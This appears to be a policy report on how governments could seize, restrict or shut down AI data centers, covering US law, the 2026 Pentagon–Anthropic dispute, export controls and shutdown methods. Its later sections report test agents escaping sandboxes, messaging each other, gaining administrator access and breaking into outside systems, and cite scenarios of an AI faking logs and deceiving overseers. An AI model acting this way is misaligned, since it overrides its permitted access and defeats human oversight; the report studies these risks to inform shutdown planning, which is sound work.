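| Commanding the operators | Working chips, power and cooling, with technicians | The developer's keys, software and researchers |
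| Compelling the developer | A working service, and perhaps the weights | Willing staff, and certainty that the model does what the state wants |
| Restricting releases | A veto over who may use a model | Chips, weights and any service of its own |

Suppose police occupy the largest site of Larch, the hypothetical developer. They have the chips within minutes. But Larch encrypts the files that hold the weights and keeps the keys elsewhere, and the engineers who manage the machines work in another city. Once those engineers notice the raid, they can withdraw the keys and lock the site's management software.

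The decrypted weights in the chips' memory are more exposed. A skilled team could try to copy them while the machines were running. Cutting the power would erase them, so a clumsy police raid could destroy the copy the government wanted. Confidential computing would make copying harder only if it could withstand people with physical access to the chips.

Even without Larch's weights, the government could run its own model on the chips, or one whose weights are public. A lack of spare chips would reduce computing capacity only slowly. If 5% failed each year and the government could not replace any, 86% would still work after three years. A lack of replacement pumps, network parts or software updates might cause trouble sooner.

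States have had mixed success running seized assets without the previous owner. After Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left and a British-led boycott nearly stopped its exports. Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956 and kept ships moving even after most of the foreign pilots walked out. Serving a finished model may be more like running the canal, since much of the work is routine. Training a new frontier model requires scarce researchers and a steady supply of chips, so a state on bad terms with researchers and chip suppliers would struggle.

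Commanding the operators avoids some of these problems. At Abilene, the government could order Oracle, which owns the chips, to run official work ahead of OpenAI's. The technicians would stay and the cooling would keep running, but Oracle could not hand over a model that only OpenAI could decrypt. At Lake Mariner, the government might have to deal separately with the company that leases the buildings, the owner of the chips, and Anthropic.

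Compelling the developer can give the state the most, including a working model and people who know how to improve it. But this approach also depends most on cooperation. Researchers can resign, and those who stay can work slowly or leave out something important without an outsider noticing.

### Powers in American law

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is the main law for directing American companies in the name of national defense. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in the act. The first lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' orders, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. The second lets the president make companies accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities." Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its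 limits are uncertain.

Cloud companies already sell computing time, so an order giving the government priority at a data center that rents out its chips would probably have a strong legal basis. An owner that uses all its chips itself would have a better objection, because the regulations let a company refuse to provide a service it does not normally perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

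According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the law also requires the president to find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A president could plausibly make that finding about AI chips.

In 1950 the DPA also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The remaining powers could give the government first use of a site while leaving the owner in possession.

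Most of these powers will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that Congress earlier extended them from January 30 to September 30, 2026. The latest extension is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of a stopgap funding law. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in September.

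In April, a committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a House bill that would renew the DPA until 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The restriction is weaker than it looks, because a president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress.

*Emergency economic powers* come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can block transactions that involve foreign-owned property. The president can confiscate property only after an attack or during armed hostilities, and only from foreigners involved in them. The law could affect a Gulf investor's stake in an American data center or a foreign customer's account, but it gives the president little power over a data center that Americans own and use.

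Eminent domain allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Congress has to authorize the purchase and provide the money. The government can take ownership as soon as it files a declaration in court and deposits its estimate of the price, leaving any dispute over value for later. A 1-gigawatt site would cost about $30 billion, which would be a serious obstacle.

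The government could instead take a site temporarily. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner was owed compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. The owner of an AI site would make the same claim for a much larger sum.

A provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948 comes closest to letting the government seize a data center. If a company refuses certain military orders, the president may take possession of its plant or other facility and operate it. But the provision refers to "articles or materials," so a cloud company would argue that it doesn't cover computing time.

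*Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) limits a president who acts without such a law. That April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman the power to do this. The DPA still included its requisition power at the time, but the government had considered the procedure too slow.

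In a concurring opinion that courts still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest with Congress's authorization, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies Congress. Truman's case was in the weakest group because Congress had considered seizure as a way to settle strikes and rejected it.

A president who sent troops into an AI data center without authorization from Congress would probably lose in court. But the courts took about eight weeks to end the 1952 seizure of the steel mills, and copying a model's weights to another site can take only minutes. Even if a court ordered the government to return the building and delete the weights, nobody could be sure every copy was gone.

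### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to give the military unrestricted use of the company's Claude model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either invoke the Defense Production Act or label the company a "supply chain risk" and stop using its products. Anthropic confirmed both threats and refused to drop its two restrictions, on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

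Rozenshtein explains that the strength of the government's case under the DPA would depend on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits, the government could say it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it offered no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Such an order would also raise the question of whether training a model is protected speech.

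Two other points from Rozenshtein suggest why the threat mattered despite its doubtful legal basis. Defying a DPA order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest while asking a court to suspend the order. And several competitors had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, which left Anthropic isolated.

The Pentagon chose the label and confirmed it in a letter that Anthropic received on March 4, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation," according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In September, however, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon in a case about a parallel designation under a different rule.

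*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse military tasks. Occupying a data center would not remove that worry. A state that depends on a developer for new versions must also trust that developer, and it may lack the expertise to find a hidden change. The Pentagon could break with Anthropic because it had other suppliers. If only one company had a model of decisive military value, the government would have a stronger motive to compel that company, and more to lose if the company's staff refused.

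### Two models withdrawn by letter

The clearest example of a government controlling AI without entering a data center came in June 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an order that called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was part of what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a new system of de facto licensing for AI models.

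The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. The government did not touch the machines, which kept running Anthropic's other models.

Officials were apparently worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that could help people find security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the method had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the letter it received gave no details, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

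The legal basis was new, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

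An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Office of Rep. Liccardo questioned how far the new use of export controls might extend (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to.

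On June 26, the department let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew all the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government can thus change a company's behavior with an order and withdraw the order before a court rules on whether it was legal.

The government gained influence over later releases. In its June 26 letter, it said Anthropic had promised to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It is unclear what that meant in practice. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish what had persuaded officials to lift the controls.

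The order may also have affected a competitor. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after officials approved in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article also by Conner for the think tank Center for American Progress, calls the treatment of Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to such a threat, though it might have agreed anyway.

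Just Security, a legal website, argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory licensing scheme that no statute authorized. In practice, the government got some of the same results through one temporary order and a series of requests. By mid-October the government still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered.

The order did not give the government any chips, a copy of the weights, or a service it could run without Anthropic. A similar order also could not recall a model whose weights were already public, because its developer no longer controls the copies (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

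### When the site is abroad

A foreign host state has its own police, courts and emergency laws. Brookings divides the political risk into jurisdiction and dependency. Jurisdiction is a risk because the host may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how a site operates. Dependency is a risk because if American developers come to rely on sites that would be expensive to replace, the host can use those sites as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Military attack is a separate danger.

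These risks apply to friendly countries too. In September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to gain a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, without occupying any factory. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which handled most of the company's packaging, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November. A host government's legal power over a company may not extend to important parts of the business in other countries.

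The Brookings paper sets out questions for a longer project and does not estimate how likely any of this is. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google builds data centers abroad. The paper argues that the risk of a foreign site depends on who operates it, what work runs there, and how closely the host's interests match those of the United States. It does not oppose foreign sites in general.

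In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements for large AI sites in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Under the plan for Stargate UAE, the Emirati company G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns, is leading the construction in Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, it agreed to develop a 500-megawatt site with xAI. Each host government therefore already has influence through ownership and might be able to change how a site is run without formally seizing anything.

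The United States keeps some leverage through chip exports. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, each allocation is less than a tenth of the capacity now at Abilene. A host that wanted a complete frontier site would need more approvals, which gives it a reason to keep to the US conditions. The announcements did not cover who would hold the encryption keys or what would happen if the host seized the data center.

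A company's bargaining position with a host government usually weakens once it has built something it can't move. The effect is smaller with AI data centers because the chips age quickly. If chips lose their value evenly over five years, a government that seized $15 billion of them and could not buy more would lose $3 billion of value each year. Seizure would also deter other investors. That should discourage governments from seizing data centers for profit, but one in a war or a succession crisis might accept the loss for a few months of use.

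### Data embassies, remote disabling and separate workloads

A *data embassy* is a set of computers that the host country agrees to treat much like another state's embassy. Estonia has kept backups of important government records in a Luxembourg data center under a 2017 agreement, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's section without Estonia's consent. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under the law of another country.

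A data embassy can settle which country's courts may demand the data. It works only while the host keeps its promise, and it doesn't stop the host from cutting off power or refusing visas to engineers. Even real embassies depend on the host's restraint. When militants took over the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's government endorsed the takeover and ignored an order from the International Court of Justice to end it.

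Owners can also try to make a captured site useless. In one design, each chip needs a digital permit from the owner at regular intervals. Suppose the chips at Larch's foreign site need a new permit every day. If the host state seizes the site and Larch stops issuing permits, the chips stop within 24 hours. The chips must shut down when no permit arrives, because otherwise the host could keep them running by disconnecting the site from the internet.

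Such a switch would also let a hacker who obtained the signing key disable healthy sites, and a lost connection could interrupt service. Nvidia publicly rejected built-in kill switches in 2025, partly because they would give attackers a way in. A host may also refuse to pay for a site that a foreign government could turn off. Disabling the chips also wouldn't stop anyone from using weights they had already copied.

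A developer can withhold the decryption keys for its model weights without any special feature in the chips. This protects encrypted files, but the host government still has the hardware and can load a different model onto it.

Separating work by country limits what a host government can seize. Larch could train new models at home and send only an older model abroad. If the host seized the foreign site, it would not get the newest weights or research code. It would still get 20% of Larch's computing capacity, and Larch's customers in the region might lose their service. The separation is hard to maintain when chips are scarce, because Larch can't use the foreign site for its most valuable work.

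### Would fewer sites be easier to seize?

The number of sites hardly matters when the US government uses a lawful order. It can send one letter to Larch's headquarters whether Larch has two domestic sites or twenty. The June order affected every site serving Anthropic's two models, and officials did not need to know where any of them were.

A government's legal control over compute depends more on how much of it belongs to a few companies, or is in one country, than on how many sites hold it. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and most of it belongs to five American companies. The US government could therefore affect most of the world's AI compute through orders to their headquarters, though foreign governments would dispute some of those orders. Its legal reach would stay the same if the companies spread their chips over twice as many American sites.

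The number of sites matters more when a state uses force. The state needs people at each site to guard the entrances, keep the cooling running and secure the network links. Twenty simultaneous operations are also harder to keep secret than three, and if news gets out after the first raid, the developer has time to withdraw the keys at the other sites. A large national government could still manage twenty, particularly since the locations are public.

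A government would gain more from seizing a data center that several companies share. A raid on Colossus 2, for example, would interrupt work by SpaceX, Anthropic and Cursor. But all three would then have a reason to fight it in court, and the government would have to work out whose models and data it was entitled to see.

Spreading sites across countries limits a single government's control much more than adding sites at home. If Larch's home government seized both domestic sites, the foreign site could keep operating only if someone there had the keys and the host government protected it, which would leave Larch dependent on that government instead.

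### If a faction takes control

Part of a government might try to seize frontier AI for its own purposes, such as keeping a president in office after a lost election. Seizing power has usually required many soldiers and officials to obey, and any of them might refuse. A faction with a very capable model could use it for surveillance, hacking or planning, and would then need fewer people. There is no known case of this, and it is uncertain how many people today's models could replace.

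A faction has limited support, so the number of sites matters more to it than to a united government. Suppose the faction has a 20% chance of gaining control of each site, independently of the others, and all sites are the same size. The table shows its chances of reaching three goals.

| What the faction needs | 1 site | 3 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one site, with a copy of the model | 20% | 49% | 89% |
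| At least half of the compute | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Every site | 20% | 0.8% | Almost zero |

Spreading compute across more sites makes it easier to capture one copy of a model but harder to capture most of the machines. Which matters more depends on how much compute a faction's plan requires. A small group might manage with one copy and a few racks, but it would need much more compute to run millions of tasks at once or to stop its opponents from using the same model.

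The chances are not independent, because a faction that controlled the defense ministry, or a few executives at the developer, could gain access to all the sites at once. In that case, ten sites would be much less safe than the table suggests.

A faction may not need to seize a data center by force. The Center for American Progress, a longtime opponent of the administration, points out that when officials decide in secret who gets early access to a model, they could give it to one political party before an election and refuse the other. They could also delay one company's release while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but without published rules it would be hard to tell favoritism from caution.

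Larch can make a takeover harder by dividing the key that decrypts its model weights among several parties. For example, using the key could require agreement from any two of Larch, the owner of the chips and an independent trustee. One disloyal official or executive could not then unlock the model alone. But the arrangement protects only copies that are still encrypted, and a faction could threaten two key holders instead of one. Having few sites may help, because inspectors could visit each of them often and notice unexplained work or unfamiliar guards.

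### When public control may be legitimate

A government takeover can be legitimate. An elected government may have a better claim than a private company to decide how a dangerous or militarily decisive technology is used, because voters can remove the government but not the company's executives. Governments have also taken over whole industries and later returned them. The United States took control of its railroads in December 1917, during the First World War. In March 1918, Congress passed a law that set the owners' compensation and required the government to return the railroads after the war, which it did in March 1920.

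Some critics of the government's actions in 2026 accept the need for public authority. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress says Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to the Pentagon and a supplier.

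The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, is more skeptical. It argues that a control point built with good intentions will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The quick change from a voluntary framework to a binding order in June 2026 somewhat supports that warning. But the Commerce Department acted under existing laws, so refusing to pass a new one would not remove the danger. A statute with deadlines and court review would at least give a company or a rival party definite terms to enforce.

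Technical defenses such as split keys and remote switches work against anyone who tries to seize the site, whether a faction, a foreign army or officials with a valid court order. If Larch wants to resist the first two and still obey court orders, it has to arrange in advance how a court can release the keys.

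## Does having few sites make an emergency shutdown possible?

Having few sites makes it fairly easy to stop a large training run, because few places have enough chips for one. It helps much less with stopping a finished model, since a copy can run on a single server. A shutdown can also start late, regardless of the number of sites. When OpenAI and Anthropic found in July 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, each company began stopping tests the same day, but the first signs were already weeks or months old.

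### Three kinds of shutdown

"Shutting down AI" may mean ending one training run, ending a developer's services, or halting frontier AI across a country or the world.

| Task | Who has to act | Sites involved | Speed needed | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End one training run | The developer or the owner of the chips | One, or a few linked sites | Minutes to days | Little, if only the training job stops |
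| End a developer's services | The developer, the owners it rents from, and customers with their own copies | Every site with a running copy | Minutes, if the model is doing harm | Whatever customers have built on the model |
| Halt frontier AI | Governments, and every developer and owner | About a hundred known large sites and many smaller ones | Days to begin, then months or years of enforcement | Research, and businesses that depend on AI |

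The first task, stopping a training run, is the simplest. If Larch, the hypothetical developer with three sites, sees something wrong in a run, an engineer can cancel the job and customers will hardly notice. Stopping is often not urgent, because a model that is only learning to predict text can't act on the world. It is more urgent during reinforcement learning, when the model may be running code and using tools.

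To end its services, Larch has to succeed at every site that runs the model. If each site has a probability r of stopping on time, independently of the others, the chance that all n sites stop is:

P = rⁿ

If each site has a 95% chance of stopping on time (r = 95%), all three of Larch's sites stop on time in 86% of cases. That falls to 54% with 12 sites and below 1% with 100. Concentration therefore makes a full shutdown more likely, provided the sites don't all depend on one faulty command system.

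Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 while its other models kept running on the same machines, which shows that a developer can end a service without closing any site. But a developer may have no way to stop copies that customers run on their own premises.

A general halt would be a far larger task. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database hold roughly 46% of the world's AI compute, so if governments closed all of them, about half of that compute would still be running.

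### Software, networks, power and chips

Each way of stopping a model works at a different level of the system.

| Means | Speed | Undoing it | Other damage | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop jobs in software | Seconds to minutes | Easy, from a saved copy | Little | Monitoring, management software and accounts that nobody has compromised |
| Cut network links | Minutes with the operator's help, longer without it | Easy | Every tenant loses its connection | Finding every link |
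| Cut power | Seconds once someone opens the breakers | Hours or days to restart | Every tenant stops, and the grid may suffer | Control of generators as well as the grid supply |
| Disable chips | Until each chip's permit expires | Easy, with a new permit | Only the chosen chips stop | Secure hardware in every chip |

Stopping jobs in software is the best method as long as the software can be trusted. It can be very precise. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the agent's credentials. An agent with credentials that nobody knows about could escape such a switch.

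*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options as escalating steps, from monitoring to disconnection from the electrical grid. The paper points out that a capable AI system could cause several steps to fail at once by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown, showing them false monitoring data, or taking over the computers that would carry out the order.

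Cutting the network isolates a model without stopping its computation. The data center's operator can do this fairly easily. A government acting without the operator's cooperation must reach many private companies, and one missed link may keep the model connected.

Cutting power depends least on software, because staff can open breakers by hand, but it also stops every other tenant at the site.

If a government asks only the utility to cut power, the site may keep running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. During a heat wave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to switch to their generators to free up electricity for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Some sites hardly need the grid,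 and *Power First* (Vincent 2026) describes on-site generation changing from a backup into a permanent supply.

An abrupt shutdown can also destabilize the grid. Savalia (2026) reports in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that data centers in the region of PJM, the grid operator that covers Virginia, dropped about 3 gigawatts of demand within seconds in 2026. That was about twice the size of the 2024 incident in Northern Virginia. Owens (2026) argues in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that reliability rules have to address such behavior. The five largest AI sites have about 4.4 gigawatts of IT power combined, but they are on different grids and some generate their own electricity, so shutting them down together would not remove the full 4.4 gigawatts from a single grid. Still, winding down the jobs over several minutes would be safer than cutting the power abruptly.

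Disabling chips remotely could work even at sites nobody has found. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that run only with a valid license, and Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against attack. The method would not work on older chips. If every new chip had the feature and the world's compute kept tripling each year, older chips would make up a ninth of the total after two years, but they would still provide as much compute as all the AI chips in the world today.

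### Backups that undo a shutdown

Engineers design large AI systems to keep working when a site fails. If Larch cuts the power at its training site, the software elsewhere may treat the loss as a breakdown. It can redirect users to the other two sites and restart training from the latest saved copy. With decoupled training, the other sites would not have to pause.

A daily backup would save Larch 14 weeks of delay after an attack on its largest site, but it could also allow someone to restart a training run that Larch was trying to end in an emergency shutdown.

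Larch therefore needs a shutdown command that its systems can distinguish from a failure. The command would first turn off automatic restarts, then stop the jobs at every site, and then lock the saved copies so nobody could load them without new approval. Deleting the copies would usually be a mistake, because investigators need them and the alarm may be false. After its July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model responsible.

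A full drill of the shutdown command would interrupt the service. Larch could test the command on one site at a time, but that would not show whether the other sites would take over the work. It could instead rehearse the full command on a small copy of the whole system.

The command is also a tempting target, because someone who stole it could stop Larch's work with one message. Without it, a saboteur would normally have to attack all three sites and then the backups.

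### What survives when the largest sites close

Suppose a government learns that Larch is training a dangerous model on 100,000 chips and closes the dozen largest sites in the country. The run ends, because few other sites could provide that many chips, and those that could are already being used for other work.

Saved copies of the model are harder to deal with, because any copy held by a customer, a thief or another site would remain after all 12 sites closed. A 1-terabyte model fits in one modern eight-chip server, because a rack at Fairwater has 14 terabytes of memory for 72 chips, or almost 1.6 terabytes for every eight.

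Closing the sites would limit a surviving copy of a model without eliminating it. One server could still keep a few agents working day and night, although it couldn't train a successor or serve millions of people.

Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that can run a trained model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that can train one. In their main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The model begins breaking into other organizations while sending the firm false logs. The original developer can't switch it off, and nobody has a full list of the accounts it uses.

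They think cutting power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. They warn that it probably won't work if the system can move to other machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has already spread around the world and threatens humanity. It considers three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone.

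Nuclear explosions in space would create electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, ordinary walls and surge protection might save many of the machines. The power grid is more vulnerable, which may be why Delaney expects a few explosions to do a lot of harm. People would lose the power and communications they needed to fight the AI, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack.

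Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself or coordinate its copies, but the internet has no central switch. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would still work. The existing copies would also keep running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

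*Specialized AI tools* could compete with the rogue AI for computing power or delete it from infected machines. Vermeer considers these tools relatively promising but highly speculative, since one strong enough to do this might also be hard to control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so prevention matters most, and governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis. The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers. Vermeer thinks these would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse when authorities can identify specific targets. Concentration helps in those cases, while the AI still depends on a few known places.

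### How long it took to notice

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence on how quickly developers can detect and stop their own systems.

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

- On May 12, during a training run, an agent left its first message for other agents.
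- On May 26, an agent reached the internet without permission. One OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May.
- On July 5, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and began fixing the affected system. It did not know the full significance of the agents' messages, and testing resumed.
- On July 8, agents regained internet access. They broke into Hugging Face's systems over the following days.
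- On July 19, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

The alert came 54 days after the first unauthorized internet access and about a week after the break-in. By then, the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. That access supports the concern that a dangerous system might control some of the software needed to stop it.

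The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. The two victims it had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins.

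According to Rigsby's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*, Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, that the review had missed. SecurityWeek reported that the model had tried to abandon its task, but a flaw in the test prevented it. The incident might not have happened if the model had been able to stop.

The delays came from gaps in monitoring and from staff who did not pass on or understand the warning signs, so having fewer data centers would not have helped anyone notice sooner. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

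Even good monitoring misses some attacks. Axios reports that in a test, Anthropic's monitoring missed the same 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

These cases may overstate the delay for public services, because both companies switched off some of their usual safeguards for the tests. They may also understate the difficulty of an actual emergency, because the agents were mostly trying to solve their assigned tasks and neither company describes them as resisting a shutdown.

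Under OpenAI's new rule, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, though the company eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends partly on how quickly data can leave the network. In that time, a 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry 22.5 terabytes, enough for many copies of a 1-terabyte model. A link limited to 1 megabit per second of outgoing data could send only 225 megabytes. Egress limits meant to prevent theft therefore also give staff more time to decide whether to shut down.

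People also have to agree that there is an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It reports that a key need was to establish who or what was behind the attack. Until they knew that, participants could not tell whose data center to close.

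### Who could order a shutdown?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut power to a data center to stop an AI system. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Officials might ignore legal obstacles in a catastrophe, but the paper is about less extreme cases, in which they would probably hesitate.

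In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under their control. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

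A narrower California law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

Congress is considering a federal version, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu wanted the bill passed before the new Congress begins in January.

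The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day, as James (2026) reported in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Those fines might not be enough to make a developer comply. Idle chips at a 1-gigawatt site lose about $8 million of value a day, so a developer ordered to stop using 5 gigawatts would lose about $40 million a day by obeying. It would lose less if it could use the chips for another model.

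The bill also exempts incidents that occur during red-teaming, which means deliberately testing a system for dangerous behavior. Developers need some freedom to run such tests. But the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during cybersecurity tests, so the exemption, read broadly, might cover the cases that have caused the most alarm.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. This power concerns the European market, so it would not stop a training run in Texas. The process can also begin with an evaluation or talks with the company, which makes it better suited to a dispute lasting weeks than to an emergency.

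At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also made a voluntary commitment not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The commitment covers the decision to stop, but it gives outsiders no way to check that a company could stop quickly.

### Monitoring an agreed halt

A lasting halt would need an agreement among governments, because a country that stopped alone might fall behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that advances toward superintelligence. People could keep using current AI applications that were safe.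 The draft relies heavily on verification because the two countries don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

Satellites can't show what a data center's chips are computing, and they can miss smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward, with searches for secret data centers as a supplement. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors would have fewer places to watch.

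Under this approach, inspectors would count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. Future chips might instead prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. That method needs better hardware security, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. A data center could keep a record of its jobs, and inspectors could rerun a sample at a computer center that both countries trusted, though such a center would be difficult to build. If the verified jobs accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would remain for a forbidden training run.

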